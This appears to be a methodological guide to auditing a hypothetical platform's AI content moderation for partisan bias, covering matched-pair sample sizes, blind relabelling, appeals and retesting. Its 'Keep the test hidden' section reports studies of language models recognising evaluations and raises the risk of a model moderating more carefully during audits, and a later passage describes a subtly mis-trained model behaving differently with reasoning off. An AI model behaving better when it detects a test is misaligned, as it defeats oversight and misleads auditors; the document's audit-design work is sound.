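The required number depends mostly on how often pairs split. If s is the share of pairs that split and δ is the margin, Lakens' method for paired data gives this approximation when there is no true difference:

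pairs needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s / δ²

The 1.645 sets the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 gives a truly neutral system an 80% chance of passing. If 10% of pairs split and the margin is 2 percentage points, the audit needs 8.56 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,140 pairs.

That figure assumes independent pairs. Writing 2,140 good templates is a lot of work, so the auditors will want to reuse each one with different insults, names and phrasings. Variants of one template tend to produce similar results, so each adds less information than a new template would. With m variants per template and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of pairs has to grow by this factor:

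1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the audit needs 3.7 times as many pairs, or about 7,900 from 793 templates. An auditor who ignored the correlation would report a confidence interval only about half as wide as it should be.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten versions, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with more questions per group, the factor was about 3. But Miller measured scores on school-type questions, so Plaza's auditors should run a small pilot to estimate the correlation and the share of pairs that split.

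| Situation (10% of pairs split) | Independent pairs | Pairs with ten variants per template |
|---|---|---|
| Margin 2 points, no true difference, 80% power | 2,140 | 7,900 |
| The same with 90% power | 2,710 | 10,000 |
| Margin 2 points, true difference 0.5 points, 80% power | 2,750 | 10,200 |
| Margin 2 points, true difference 1 point, 80% power | 6,180 | 22,900 |
| Margin 1 point, no true difference, 80% power | 8,560 | 31,700 |

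Proving that a system's bias is acceptably small takes a much larger test if the system has a slight bias than if it has none. Plaza is unlikely to be perfectly neutral, so a test planned around a true difference of zero may be too small. Adding variants of each template is a poor substitute for adding templates. If results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs at least 640 templates, however many variants each one has.

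### Vary what shouldn't matter

The main test uses Plaza's real policy prompt and an author with no visible politics. A second experiment varies the context of the post, using three author profiles (neutral, a supporter of A, a supporter of B), three versions of the text around the rules (neutral, friendly to A, friendly to B), five wordings of the policy and two languages, for a total of 90 combinations.

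Testing all 7,900 pairs under every combination would mean running more than 700,000 pairs, so the auditors take a sample, as Debevc and colleagues did. At 100 pairs per combination, they need 9,000 in total. Each author profile then appears with 3,000 pairs and each policy wording with 1,800, which is enough to see the broad effect of a profile or a wording. The 100 pairs for any single combination are far too few to judge it.

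The cues should resemble what appears on the platform. A profile that mentions delivering leaflets for Party A is more realistic than one that announces "I am a committed supporter of Party A." Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted their survey answers even when the asker claimed to work for a progressive or conservative think tank instead of declaring a party, though the shift was smaller.

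Native speakers of the second language, from both parties, should check that the translated insults are as harsh as the originals. If the system fails only with a policy wording that Plaza doesn't use, its live decisions haven't failed the audit, but Plaza knows that its next edit to the policy could introduce a bias.

### Sample real decisions, including posts left up

Matched pairs only cover posts that work equally well about either party. To find other errors, the auditors draw a random sample of real political posts from the past three months. They sort the posts by the party criticised, so they don't have to guess the writers' politics.

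Wrongful removals are easiest to study because they are all among the posts Plaza removed. Missed violations are scattered among the far more numerous posts left up. Suppose that, for every million posts criticising each party, Plaza leaves up 5,000 violations against A and 7,940 against B. A random sample of 2,000 surviving posts per party would contain about 10 violations against A and 16 against B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

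Classifier scores make the search more efficient. Suppose that 50,000 of the surviving posts criticising A have middling scores, and that these contain 4,000 of the 5,000 missed violations. Taking 1,500 of the 2,000 sampled posts from this group reduces the standard error of the estimate only from about 1,560 missed violations to 1,410, because each violation found among the low-scoring posts then counts as almost 2,000 in the estimate. Taking about 620 from the middling group and 1,380 from the rest reduces it to about 980. The auditors must then weight each sampled post by the number of posts it represents.

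### Relabel the posts blind

The auditors take 2,000 removed posts and 2,000 that were left up for each party, 8,000 in all. Three supporters of each party judge every post against the written rule. That makes 48,000 judgements, or 800 hours of work at one judgement a minute.

The labellers see the post and enough of the conversation to understand it. They don't see the system's decision or the author's name, and removed posts and posts left up appear in random order. For some posts, other labellers could see a version with "[Party]" in place of the party's name. If they judge it more leniently than the labellers who saw the original, the difference gives only a rough measure of labellers' favouritism, because masking can also hide context they need.

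The auditors then calculate the results under each of the ways of combining labels.

### Read the results by side

The figures in this table are invented. They count each removal as a flag and show the estimates per million posts criticising each party.

| Invented results | Posts criticising A | Posts criticising B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Permitted posts | 980,000 | 980,000 |
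| Violations removed | 15,000 | 12,060 |
| Violations left up | 5,000 | 7,940 |
| Permitted posts wrongly removed | 5,880 | 2,940 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| False positive rate | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Plaza is equally accurate on posts about each party, making 10,880 mistakes per million, but its mistakes favour Party A. It removes more permitted criticism of A than of B, and it leaves up more abuse of B than of A.

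The false positive rate is 0.3 percentage points higher for posts criticising A than for posts criticising B. The rules permit 980,000 of every million posts criticising A, so the gap adds 2,940 wrongful removals per million posts. If users publish three million such posts a month, the gap adds about 8,800 wrongful removals a month.

The panel would judge about 28% of the 2,000 removed posts criticising A to be wrongful removals, and about 20% of the 2,000 criticising B. The false positive rate for criticism of A is then twice the rate for criticism of B, with a 90% interval from about 1.8 to 2.2. The whole interval is above 1.25, so Plaza fails this standard. The interval would be wider if many of the posts came from the same few users or campaigns.

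Suppose Plaza nevertheless passes the matched-pair test, with a difference of only 0.6 points. Both results can be correct. The language model may treat identical sentences alike but misclassify slogans that only critics of A use. Or A's supporters may report more posts, so that human reviewers see more criticism of A and make more mistakes on it. The auditors can distinguish between these explanations by comparing the classifier's scores, the model's verdicts and the reviewers' decisions on the same posts.

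### Strict with everyone, or only with one side?

A high false positive rate doesn't by itself show political bias. Suppose two systems judge the same 1,000 pairs of permitted criticism:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both versions | 80 | 5 |
| Flags only the criticism of A | 10 | 30 |
| Flags only the criticism of B | 10 | 5 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 9.0% / 9.0% | 3.5% / 1.0% |

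System X is much too strict, but equally so with both parties. System Y makes far fewer mistakes, but it favours A. The average of the two parties' error rates measures general strictness (9% for X, 2.25% for Y), and the difference between them measures partisan asymmetry (0 points for X, 2.5 for Y). An audit should always report both. X needs a higher threshold or a clearer rule. A higher threshold for Y would probably reduce errors without making them even between the parties.

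When Plaza compares an old version with a new one, the result can depend on the scale. If wrongful removals fall from 0.6% to 0.4% for criticism of A and from 0.3% to 0.2% for criticism of B, the gap in percentage points shrinks by a third, but critics of A still wrongly lose posts twice as often as critics of B. The auditors should say in advance whether they will judge by the difference or the ratio. When they compare two roles or instructions, the ratio of odds ratios similarly separates a change in overall strictness from a change in asymmetry.

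### Correct for many comparisons

Plaza's audit might include 24 further comparisons, covering topics, languages and author profiles. If Plaza were perfectly neutral and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 71% of the time.

Holm's method corrects for running many tests by ranking the p-values. With 24 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 / 24, the next below 0.05 / 23, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every comparison run, including those the user might prefer not to report. Plaza's auditors should do the same, because otherwise they could run 24 tests and correct only for the three they publish.

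The two main matched-pair tests need no correction for multiple testing, because Plaza has to pass both, and requiring two passes doesn't make an undeserved pass more likely. It does make a deserved pass less likely. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a neutral system would pass both only about 64% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 90% brings this to 81%, and takes about 10,000 pairs for permitted criticism and another 10,000 for violations.

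### When there are more than two parties

Comparing six parties pair by pair takes 15 comparisons, which requires a severe correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler method is to fill every template with each of the six names in turn and compare each party's flag rate with the average for the other five, as Wang and Song did for social groups. This takes only six comparisons. Adding an invented seventh party shows how the system treats a name it has no associations with.

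Merging the parties into left and right blocs would be a mistake. If the system over-protects one left-wing party and under-protects another, the left bloc as a whole looks fairly treated.

Auditors need templates more for small parties than for large ones. A party that attracts 500 critical posts a month may have ten removed, which is too few to estimate an error rate, but auditors can write as many test posts about it as they need. Some templates won't suit every party. "Resign from the government" makes sense only for parties in office, so auditors should use it only to compare those parties with one another. The test should also include protest movements and independent candidates, which no party on the panel has a reason to propose.

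### Follow the post to action and appeal

Next, the auditors send some of the pairs through the whole system from test accounts that only they and Plaza's reviewers can see, so that no member of the public receives a threat. They record the score, the model's verdict, the final action and the time it took. When Plaza wrongly removes both versions of a permitted pair, the auditors appeal both and compare the outcomes.

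Testing a copy of a system is an imperfect substitute for testing the system itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations through new models to predict how often they would misbehave. Most of the predictions were fairly close, but one type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently because the replay differed from the real environment.

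Appeals can also hide a bias. Suppose critics of A appeal 60% of their wrongful removals, critics of B appeal 30%, and Plaza restores 80% of the appealed posts on both sides. Of the wrongful removals in the results table, 3,058 posts criticising A and 2,234 criticising B would stay down. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, but only because critics of A do much more work appealing. The audit should report errors before and after appeal, and how long the restored posts were missing.

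### Keep the test hidden

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of all six models it studied distinguish test prompts from real ones.

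Neither study involved judging posts against a platform's rules, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests gave much the same results as the others. But if a model moderated more carefully during audits, every result would look too good, and the precautions are simple enough to be worth taking.

The best way to keep the moderating model from recognizing a test is to mix test posts into normal traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional test items. Plaza's auditors should use the same format as ordinary posts and spread the test over several days. People should write the posts, because Li and colleagues found that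 a model's writing style affects whether other models take a text for a test. Afterwards, the auditors can ask the moderating model which posts look artificial and check whether the results differ for those posts.

Secrecy also makes it harder for Plaza to tune its system to the test sentences. The auditors publish only a few examples in advance, along with a digital fingerprint of the full set, so anyone can later confirm that they didn't swap posts after seeing the results. If the system treats the two posts differently in 1% of the pairs built from published examples but in 8% of equally difficult secret pairs, Plaza has probably tuned it to the examples.

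Plaza's computers will have logged the secret posts by the end of the audit, so each round needs new ones. The sample of real decisions is harder to manipulate. If the auditors choose the dates after Plaza has made its decisions, Plaza can't improve them, though it could still withhold unfavorable ones.

### Publish, then test again

The published report should include every registered measure, the number and direction of split pairs, the results under each way of combining labels, and all departures from the plan. It should also give the model version, policy wording, thresholds and test dates. Real users' posts stay confidential, but the panel can publish invented examples that show the same errors.

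Plaza's options for repairing a failure depend on where the failure arose. Chance and Chang found that only systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered by changing the instructions. If a fixed classifier is biased, it needs retraining. After the repair, Plaza takes the test again.

A pass applies only to the system tested. Plaza should repeat the audit when it changes the model, the policy prompt, a threshold or the languages it covers. Smaller settings matter too, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer to questions about its own interests 30 percentage points less often. So if Plaza switches off its moderator's reasoning to save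 money, it can't rely on the old result.

For each retest, the auditors should run the old and new versions side by side on the same posts. A short weekly check between retests can catch large faults, but not small ones. If the check uses 500 independent pairs and 10% of them split, the smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time is about 4 points, which is twice Plaza's margin.

### What each part misses, and what Plaza must provide

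| Part of the audit | What it can't detect | What it needs from Plaza |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Bias about slogans, codes or scandals that only one side has | Access to the live system, or at least the model and policy prompt |
| Changes of author, instructions, wording and language | Effects of cues that nobody thought to vary | The real prompt and a list of what the model sees about authors |
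| Sample of removed posts | Posts that users never wrote because they expected removal | The removed posts and the reasons for removal |
| Sample of posts left up | Very rare violations, and demotion unless Plaza reveals it | Classifier scores and demotion records |
| Blind relabelling | Prejudices that both parties' supporters share | Nothing, once the auditors have the posts |
| Test through to appeal | Rare events, such as a mass suspension on election day | Test accounts and records of each stage |
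| Retesting | Faults that appear and disappear between tests | Notice of every change |

None of these parts can show that Plaza's rules are fair.

If Plaza refused to cooperate, outsiders could still do part of the audit. With a published policy and a publicly available model, they could run the matched pairs, though they wouldn't know whether Plaza used the same prompt or thresholds. Public data can also partly replace private records. When OpenAI repeated its predictions using a public collection of chats, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent company data.

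Moderation is harder to study this way because the posts that matter most are missing from public data. Researchers could save political posts within minutes of publication and check a week later which were gone. But they would miss any posts Plaza blocked before publication, and they often couldn't tell whether Plaza or the author had deleted a missing post.
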